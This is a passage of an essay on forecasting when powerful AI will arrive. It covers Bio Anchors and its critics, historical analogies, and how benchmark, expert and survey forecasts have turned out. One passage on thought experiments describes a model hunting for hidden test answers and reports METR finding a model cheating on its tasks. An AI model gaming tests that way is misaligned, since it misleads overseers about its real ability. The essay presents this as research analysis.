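At the assumed rate, moving from the network anchor that needs the least compute to the one that needs the most adds 13 years, a bigger shift than the whole error in the growth rate causes. The median barely moves because Cotra put similar weights on either side of the middle anchor. Someone who was sure that AI needs months of feedback to learn a job would have got a very different date.

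At the observed rate, the lifetime anchor implied transformative AI by about 2025. That AI didn't arrive, so the anchor's estimate was too low. The other anchors haven't been tested yet, and the next date to check is about 2028.

### Was the method right?

Alexander thinks Cotra's structure has held up well. Progress since 2020 has come from enormous data centres and from better algorithms, whose effect can be measured as a multiple of computation, though her critics often denied this. Yet he concedes that getting one number wrong can ruin an excellent model, and that hers gave dates as early as today's median forecast less than a 10 per cent chance. Cotra had let readers change her inputs, but Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, pointed out that she had entered some of the most important ones as single values instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic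 progress would have made early dates look more likely, and a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more than one paper's worth of research.

Alexander also reports that when Crox put Epoch's figures into the successor model, it gave a date of 2030, "which matches the current vibes". Tom Davidson built that model for Open Philanthropy in 2023, and it adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Davidson guessed that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth of them. He based this guess partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

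The new growth figures alone moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. He then estimated that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, which cut the computation needed for full automation by a factor of about 5,000 and brought the date forward to late 2028. After allowing for less favourable scenarios, he settled on roughly 2030. He admitted that the 2.5 per cent was hard to ground in data. The rerun therefore replaced a number from biology with another judgemental estimate, which affects the date about as much as the corrected growth rate does.

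Agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm the model either. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so a model that now gives 2030 only matches what many forecasters already believe, and they may be looking at the same data. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that soon after the report came out, he changed Cotra's inputs to ones he found more plausible and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked him why, if the model could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round. That may well be true, but his 2030 and Crox's still depend on the judgements used as inputs.

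One critic who answered Alexander thought he had been far too kind. When people estimate a quantity by multiplying several rough guesses, their errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of 2 in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. But this works only if every guess is roughly right, and the critic saw no reason to think that the number of operations in a nematode had anything to do with AI. The critic compared this to a sensible-looking economic growth forecast that included a one in ten chance of the Second Coming and a one in ten chance of help from aliens. A prime minister who saw those assumptions would question the rest of the forecast, even though the extremes might cancel.

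Cotra's errors didn't cancel either. By Alexander's account, her smaller mistakes were all in the same direction as the large one. Errors in the same direction multiply, so five errors of a factor of 2 would put an estimate off by a factor of 32.

The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that no new paradigm had appeared. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. Much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer before answering, which could count as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had expected. Alexander thinks the change is too small to count, and the dispute is hard to settle because nobody agreed in advance how large a change would have to be. Yudkowsky deserves credit for saying that Cotra's dates were too late, but he gave no distribution that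 anyone could score.

The one success of Bio Anchors was that Cotra wrote down every input, so other people could find the bad one and measure how much it mattered. She shortened her median to 2040 within two years. But the biological comparisons were supposed to supply the one number the data couldn't, and that number is nearly as uncertain as it was in 2020. AI Futures Project has since dropped the comparison with the brain and uses METR's time horizons to set the required computation, but its forecasters still have to judge which horizon is long enough.

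### Electricity and other comparisons

People who expect slow change take their analogies from history instead of biology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors provided only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and did not provide half until around 1920. At first, owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the same shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because companies will likewise have to reorganise, and will be cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

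This conflicts with Cotra's forecast less than it seems. She asked when software could transform the economy if people used it wherever it was profitable, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long people will take to use it. Both could be right if the software exists in 2035 but the economy doesn't look different until 2060. A forecaster who cites electricity as evidence against an early date for powerful AI has switched from asking when the software will exist to asking how long people will take to use it.

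They demand that people who use past cases to estimate the risk of extinction defend the comparison, but their own comparison needs defending too, because AI also differs from electricity. Factories needed new wiring, motors and often buildings to use electricity, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI. Companies might also be able to adopt an AI that could do all of a remote worker's job much as they hire a new employee, without redesigning anything.

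People who agree on the past cases can still get very different answers from them. The shift to farming and the Industrial Revolution each raised economic growth enormously. Two such events in about 10,000 years suggest a roughly 0.5 per cent chance of another in the next twenty-five. The economist Robin Hanson counted doublings of the economy instead of years. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and now doubles about every 15, so the industrial age has already had roughly as many doublings as the farming age did. On that count, another jump this century would be unsurprising. Someone who looks only at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, finds that none raised growth tenfold. With so few cases, nobody can show statistically which way of counting is best.

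A forecaster can ask why an analogy should hold. The same causes should be at work in both cases, she should be able to say which way the known differences push the answer, and the analogy should predict something that its rivals don't. Comparing AI to factory electrification meets these tests fairly well. The shared cause is the cost of reorganising work, and AI should spread faster because computers and networks are already in place. The analogy also predicts that companies which redesign their work around AI will gain much more than those which just add it to existing jobs. A rival analogy, which compares AI to a new employee, predicts that companies will gain a lot without redesigning anything. Researchers could compare the two kinds of company in the next few years, long before anyone knows whether the full change took decades.

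The brain is a less useful analogy for estimating the missing numbers. Brains and neural networks both learn by adjusting a great many connections, but nobody knows whether their differences mean AI needs less or more compute to train. Cotra's own adjustments changed the lifetime figure by a factor of 10,000. A forecaster could have used the scaling laws, without the brain analogy, to make her successful prediction that more effective compute would keep producing better models.

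### Thought experiments as another anchor

Past data and analogies may both fail if larger models behave in new ways. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that scaling will often produce abilities nobody designed, an extreme form of the emergence that researchers have disputed in language models. Today's models would then be a poor guide to future ones. People are another guide because they can already do things that AI can't, but AI may not resemble them either. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) therefore proposes a further source of evidence, imagining a system that is extremely good at achieving some goal and working out how it would behave.

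Steinhardt came to this reluctantly. He started on what he calls the engineering side, among researchers who trust experiments on existing systems and have almost no patience with philosophical arguments about future ones, but he later decided that each side was missing something.

Suppose developers reward a model for passing tests, and the model becomes very good at getting rewards. If finding the hidden answers is easier than solving the problem, we should expect it to look for the answers. We can predict this without data, and the prediction would have been a useful warning before METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks. A graph of past scores wouldn't reveal this kind of behaviour.

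The analogy gives no estimate of how often a model would cheat, or of the year cheating would become a serious problem. It also depends on the model pursuing its goal relentlessly, and real models may be more haphazard. Somebody who imagined a model that had learned honest habits from its training data would expect different behaviour, and would need an experiment to find out which picture was closer to the truth. Researchers can use analogies like this to decide what to test for, but a forecaster who needs an estimate of the computation in a brain-sized training run, or a date for powerful AI, will have to get it somewhere else.

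## How forecasts of AI have turned out

Nobody can yet check the dates forecasters now give for powerful AI, but people have made predictions about AI since 1950, and many of their deadlines have passed. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on difficult tests and overestimated how well it would do in practical work, though they have also underestimated how much money it would make.

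### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would be able to fool 30 per cent of judges in a five-minute typed conversation. No computer could do this by 2000. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which gave a date for a machine that could think roughly as well as a person. The most common forecast was that such a machine was 15 to 25 years away, and any such forecast made before 1987 had already failed by 2012. They found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their deaths.

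Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace explained the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and both men agreed with her. The column they had taken for a list of experts recorded how people had reached their predictions, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who argued from hardware trends therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

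Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Among people working on general AI, 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Half of the predictions from this last group were for more than 75 years ahead. Occupation seems to matter, though Armstrong warned that there was very little data.

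These figures can't show which group was right. We can't know whether a predicted date of 2100 is too late until powerful AI arrives. Every prediction that fails before then, such as one that gave 1980 as the date, will have been too early, however good or bad forecasters are as a group.

People who publish predictions may also be unusually bold. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled several dozen computer scientists in the early 1970s, most apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to count all their answers as a single prediction in their collection, so the whole group gets only as much weight as one futurist.

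### Test scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 on each question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored 6.9 per cent on it. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and about 52 per cent by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high.

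*AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reported that the best score in June 2022 was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level, the forecasters had expected 57 per cent and the result was about 68. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse at recognising pictures altered to fool it.

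Google released its MATH result on the day of the deadline. If it had released the result a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7 per cent, and the same forecast would have been too high. One score on one date is therefore a poor measure of how well people understood the pace of progress. But a jump to 50 per cent would have surprised these forecasters in any month of that year. Steinhardt had also paid about 2,500 dollars for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave roughly a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50 per cent in 2026.

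Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he compared them with the actual scores, which were 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus users had done slightly better than he had, while the contest's professional forecasters had again put MMLU far too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites his two percentiles as evidence that forecasters underestimated progress again, but a result at the 41st percentile means he slightly overestimated progress on MATH.

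In 2022, Steinhardt thought AI researchers would be even worse than professional forecasters. He based this partly on hallway conversations. A year later he was more hopeful about them, because they had done fairly well when asked for exact probabilities and offered a small reward for accuracy.

He was referring to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts in 2022 and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, researchers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

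| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they weren't gloomy about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 to 4.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, but it cost 7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

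### How much one gold medal proves

On the Olympiad question, the specialists' Brier score was (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' was (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored, but a single bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Someone who gives a 2.3 per cent chance to each of 38 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen.

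The result is also weak evidence about which group to trust. The specialists' probability for it was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better view of AI should now favour the specialists by about 79 to 21. That is a real shift, but one comparable result in the other direction would cancel it.

All four results together are stronger evidence. If they were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 based on the specialists'. But the same advances in language models helped with all four, so a forecaster who was wrong about one would probably be wrong about the others. At the other extreme, if the Olympiad medal could happen only if the other three results did too, the chance of all four would be 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and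 8.6 per cent for the specialists. The right figure for each group is between these extremes, and even the upper limits suggest that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Experts were still underestimating AI progress in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys several hundred experts and superforecasters about AI. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by answering geopolitical questions in the IARPA tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between 20 November and 20 December, the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 per cent by the time the institute published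 the forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

A reader pointed out that this section had only 15 problems. The median expert had in effect predicted two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. With so few problems, a score of 33 per cent is consistent with a true success rate of about 12 to 62 per cent. Earlier, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was still too low, because the question asked for the best score, even if luck contributed to it. But AI may have improved less than the scores suggest.

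People have also been too cautious about AI's own ability to forecast. In a 2025 podcast episode, the statistician Nate Silver guessed that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two, as the institute recalled in *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026 the best models had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's test, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

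### A survey that was mostly right about 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents followed AI Digest, and many were in the first few years of a career in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

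| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
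| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The two best forecasts, for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, may look a little better than they were. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested two of the newest models on it. On FrontierMath, the 24 per cent was OpenAI's own figure for its model o3, which scored 18.7 per cent when Epoch AI tested it.

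Cybench was the largest miss among the benchmarks. The analysis suggests two causes, based on a few dozen explanations from forecasters. Some thought the tasks sounded hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about good results, since a model that wins hacking competitions might attract regulators' attention. The second group was forecasting what companies would publish, and may have been right about what the models could do.

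Participants could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. On SWE-bench Verified, 87 per cent of the ranges contained it, compared with 70 per cent on Cybench and 58 per cent on revenue. The average over all seven questions was about 77 per cent, close to the 80 per cent that good calibration requires. But many people's forecasts of the same event aren't independent tests of calibration, because one surprise can put the result outside most of their ranges.

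The survey's forecasts about danger were less accurate. OpenAI rates how risky its models are in several areas, and participants estimated the chance that each rating would rise. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that a model could give a beginner useful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time.

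Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report had underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, came third in the survey. In January 2026 she made ten more predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80 per cent chance each and five harder ones about 20 per cent each, so she expected about five successes (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). She reviewed the predictions in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and she thought it could probably make a passable visual novel. It had also proved results worthy of a top mathematics journal, which she had considered unlikely, though perhaps it couldn't yet write them up well enough to publish. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching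 her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.

### Driverless cars and faster programmers

Most of the forecasts that proved too optimistic were about real-world work rather than performance on tests. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, started giving families in Phoenix rides in 2017, but with an employee behind the wheel. It opened fully driverless rides to the public there in 2020. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began its first small robotaxi service in 2025, with an employee in each car. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.3 per cent of ride-hailing trips in the United States.

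Getting 99 per cent of questions right is an excellent result on an exam, but crashing on one trip in a hundred is unacceptable for a car. Companies developing self-driving cars had to deal with rare situations one after another, and also had to persuade regulators and passengers. Powerful AI would face similar obstacles in some jobs. Brin and Musk were selling a product and gave no probabilities, so their mistakes are better evidence about company announcements than about careful forecasting.

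In a study by METR, people with less commercial interest in AI also overestimated how much it would help. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent. Economists METR asked expected a reduction of 39 per cent, and machine-learning researchers expected 38 per cent. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they still thought it had reduced their working time by 20 per cent.

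METR ran another trial with newer AI tools later that year. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. The slowdown from the first trial may therefore have disappeared within a year. But the programmers in that trial had misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason for caution about untimed estimates, such as those of Anthropic's staff, who said in a survey that AI had roughly doubled their coding speed.

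AI 2027 made some of the same errors. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's own authors compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. The scenario had also put AI's contribution to research too high, mainly because its authors had overestimated the starting level. They later commented that METR's first trial came out only after they had published the scenario.

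Other predictions were closer. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, compared with a predicted 18 billion. The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, including its account of AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but mishandle ordinary errands. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but put the actual lead at no more than two months.

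The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly kept pace with the scenario, so the forecasters averaged within each category before averaging across categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median 84. The forecasters were grading their own predictions, so it is reassuring that they chose the lower figure. After allowing for slower growth in computation and staff, they estimated that the scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of during 2027. This estimate assumes that the rest of the scenario is right.

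A scenario that runs late doesn't necessarily discredit the forecasters' probabilities. AI 2027's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing it, Lifland told AXRP, but by the time it was published, both men's medians were later than 2027.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, placed some events too late. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the scenario as astonishingly accurate, though the wave of AI propaganda it predicted never arrived. The scenario does look impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we are more likely to hear about those who turned out to be right.

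### Did extrapolation beat judgement?

The 2022 tournament offers the fairest comparison, because the Forecasting Research Institute scored people and simple formulas on the same questions. One formula predicted no change, and the other continued the existing trend. Individual superforecasters and specialists beat neither formula. Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change formula, but none that they beat the trend formula.

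This is a good result for extrapolation, but the 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, energy and other subjects where little happens in most years, and formulas do well on such questions. But on MATH, a forecast of no change would have been absurd after June 2022, and in 2021 there was hardly any trend to extend because researchers had tested only a few models. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On one, which tested predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7 to 49 per cent within a year. A forecaster who knew this would have given a much higher probability to a jump on MATH.

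In the 2025 survey, each method had successes and failures. People who ignored the trend on Cybench guessed too low. On SWE-bench Verified, some people argued that scores quickly approach the maximum once they start climbing, and they guessed too high. The median forecast of 88 per cent left almost no room for error, since all the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87 per cent of the problems. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30 per cent too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 per cent too high, so people who adjusted to the news adjusted slightly too much.

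Extrapolation badly underestimated revenue. Many participants expected the three companies' revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, from about 6.4 billion dollars to 30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants an out-of-date starting figure of 4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only 19.2 billion.

Time horizons are the best case for adding judgement to a trend. In 2025 they grew faster than METR's original seven-month doubling time implied. AI 2027 had assumed that growth would speed up, and the 80 per cent horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of its model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The published graph mistakenly showed a different curve, and the horizon advanced at only 0.66 times the pace of that one. The assumption that growth would speed up may have been right,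 but a steady doubling time of about four months would fit the same data, so the close match over one year may have been luck.

A forecaster would have done well to start from the trend and average several people's adjustments to it. But these comparisons don't show how to tell in advance that a trend is about to change, which matters more for a ten-year forecast than for a forecast of next year's scores.

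### Why the record says little about dates

The record contains less information than the number of questions suggests. A better language model usually raises scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together. If the errors on five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7 with one another (an invented figure), the luck in their average is as large as it would be with only

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 1.3

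independent questions. A forecaster who was right about five benchmarks in 2025 may have made little more than one good guess about the pace of AI.

Researchers also favour benchmark tasks that a computer can grade, and companies then train their models to do well on the most popular benchmarks. Cotra admits that she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. People are therefore likely to hear about AI's progress where it is fastest. Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores haven't necessarily underestimated progress in work that nobody can grade.

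Readers can misunderstand what even a well-organised survey measured. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute behind the survey originally reported as the average expert's probability of that scenario. But an expert who was sure that progress would not be rapid, and expected 23 per cent of the panel to think it had been, would have answered 23. So would an expert who thought there was a 23 per cent chance of progress so obviously rapid that everyone would agree. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out, but some participants may have misread the question too, so nobody can recover the experts' probability of rapid progress from their answers.

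Forecasters can revise a forecast before anyone knows whether it was wrong. Between 2025 and 2026, Metaculus users moved their median date for "weakly general AI" later. The question requires a single system that can pass a demanding conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and play an old Atari game, among other things. The forecasters may have learned something about AI, or noticed that no company had much reason to build and test such a system. Their original date could still prove more accurate.

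The most serious gap is that accuracy on short-range questions hasn't shown us whose long-range views to believe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project says the group's accuracy would naively suggest that the world is on track for human-level machines in 2030. But the more sceptical half of the group could make the same argument for their own, later dates. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean, as do Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil, who expects powerful AI to take decades.

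Some bold forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI, which it describes as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6 per cent, using its own, more precise definition. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, that forecast and one of 20 per cent will both get excellent Brier scores, so the result will barely help anyone choose between them.

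## Whether past surprise justifies preparing for a range of outcomes

A government can't use the forecasting record to pick a date for powerful AI, but it might still learn something from how often the results surprised forecasters. People who think so argue roughly as follows:

1. AI forecasters have missed by more than their stated uncertainty allowed.
2. They still use the same methods.
3. Some possible outcomes would be very costly, and governments need to start preparing for them before anyone is certain they will happen.
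4. Governments should therefore prepare for more than the central forecast.

Someone could accept all of this and still oppose every restriction on AI companies, because the argument doesn't show which kinds of preparation would do more good than harm.

### Are forecasters still too confident?

Some well-known forecasts missed by too much, including Cotra's and the ones for mathematics and exam scores in June 2022. But in the 2025 survey, people's ranges contained almost as many results as they should have, so those forecasters were hardly overconfident.

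Forecasters can repeat a mistake for years. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the International Energy Agency kept predicting for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. AI forecasters have a mixed record of correcting their mistakes. Steinhardt did much better in his second year, and AI Futures Project has rebuilt its model, but LEAP's experts were still guessing too low on a programming benchmark in late 2025.

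If a forecaster has already widened her range because of earlier misses, a government that widens it again counts the same evidence twice. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and past surprises are no reason to widen it further.

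Even Kokotajlo, known for his early dates, gives a wide range. His median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he gives a 10 per cent chance that it won't arrive until after 2050. Ord thinks a politician who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, which Ord considers a better summary than "four years". Some of people's surprise at AI forecasts probably comes from hearing only the median.

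### Widening a forecast and shifting it

Suppose a forecaster has given 90 per cent intervals for ten quantities, and only five of the results fell inside them. In a normal distribution, 90 per cent of outcomes are within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, and half are within 0.674. She thought her intervals reached 1.645 standard deviations, but they seem to have reached only 0.674. Her distributions should therefore have been wider by a factor of

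1.645 / 0.674 = 2.4

Ten results are enough to show that she is overconfident, but too few to show by how much. If each of her intervals had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the ten quantities were unrelated, she would get five or fewer right about once in 600 times. But her true success rate could plausibly be from 19 to 81 per cent, so the right factor could be as low as 1.25 or as high as 7.

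Suppose that in late 2026 she gives a median of 14 years until powerful AI, with a 90 per cent interval from half that to twice that, or 2033 to 2054. Because a wait can't be negative, it makes sense to widen the ratio instead of adding years at both ends. The factor of 2 becomes 2^2.4, or about 5.3, and her interval now runs from 2029 to 2100.

Widening her distribution is the right correction if AI was faster than she expected about as often as it was slower. If it was faster in all five misses, she doesn't need a wider distribution. In that case, half of the results were beyond the fast end of her intervals and none were beyond the slow end, which is what she would see if her distributions had the right width but were centred too late. She should move her median to the old fast end, seven years away. If four misses were fast and one was slow, she should widen her distribution somewhat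 and also move her median earlier.

| Her misses | Median | 90% interval | Chance within 4 years | Chance of more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2040 | 2033–2054 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Evenly split: widen | 2040 | 2029–2102 | 11% | 15% |
| All fast: shift | 2033 | 2030–2040 | 9% | almost 0 |
| Four fast, one slow: both | 2035 | 2028–2065 | 19% | 5% |

Widening a forecast's range and shifting the forecast earlier raise the chance of powerful AI within four years by similar amounts, but widening also makes a very long wait much more likely. Someone who cites past surprise only as a reason to expect powerful AI soon assumes that when past forecasts were wrong, progress was nearly always faster than predicted.

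Forecasts of AI benchmark scores and revenue have mostly been too low. But people expected driverless cars too early and overestimated how much AI would help experienced programmers, and every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early. It isn't obvious which of these records is the best guide to when powerful AI will arrive, so the case for widening the range of forecast dates is stronger than the case for moving it much earlier.

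A forecaster who knows why her forecast was wrong can do better than either. Cotra's largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. She should correct that rate, which brings her date forward, and then widen her forecast only enough to cover the remaining uncertainty about the rate.

### Why the width matters to a government

Winter and Bullock point out that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. Suppose a testing laboratory takes four years to build, and a minister is deciding whether to wait three years before starting. If she waits, the chance that powerful AI arrives before the laboratory is ready rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent on the uncorrected forecast in the table, from 11 to 25 per cent on the widened forecast, and from 9 to 50 per cent on the shifted one. Waiting might be reasonable on the uncorrected forecast,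 but it would be hard to defend on the other two.

Ord warns ministers against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date they like. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as before because the experts also think it may not erupt. Ord also thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear would be a mistake, because by then only blunt, last-minute measures will be left.

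The mayor of a town near a volcano should prepare for an eruption even if volcanologists have never been wrong. Likewise, the main reasons to prepare for powerful AI are that being late would be harmful and preparation takes time. Those reasons are enough unless the chance of powerful AI is tiny. Past surprise matters because it gives us reason to doubt a forecaster who says the chance is tiny.

A government that takes a wide forecast seriously also has to prepare for a long wait. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28 per cent chance that the AI he describes will arrive during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after, and 24 per cent for later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

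By 2035 the leading companies and methods might be different, and China might have a strong chip industry. People who had warned of danger in 2027 might have lost credibility. Ord therefore wants more long-term projects, such as founding research fields and training students. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. He told Robert Wiblin in an August 2026 interview that governments should insure against early AI and also work on institutions and treaties that may take many years.

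### Surprise on tests and surprise in the world

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI has done surprisingly well on benchmarks and still expect its economic effects to arrive slowly, because companies take a long time to reorganise. But they limit this argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to reorganise a company. Surprising results on hacking tests are therefore a better guide to future harm than surprising exam scores are to future employment, and the 2025 survey's largest error in forecasting benchmarks was on hacking.

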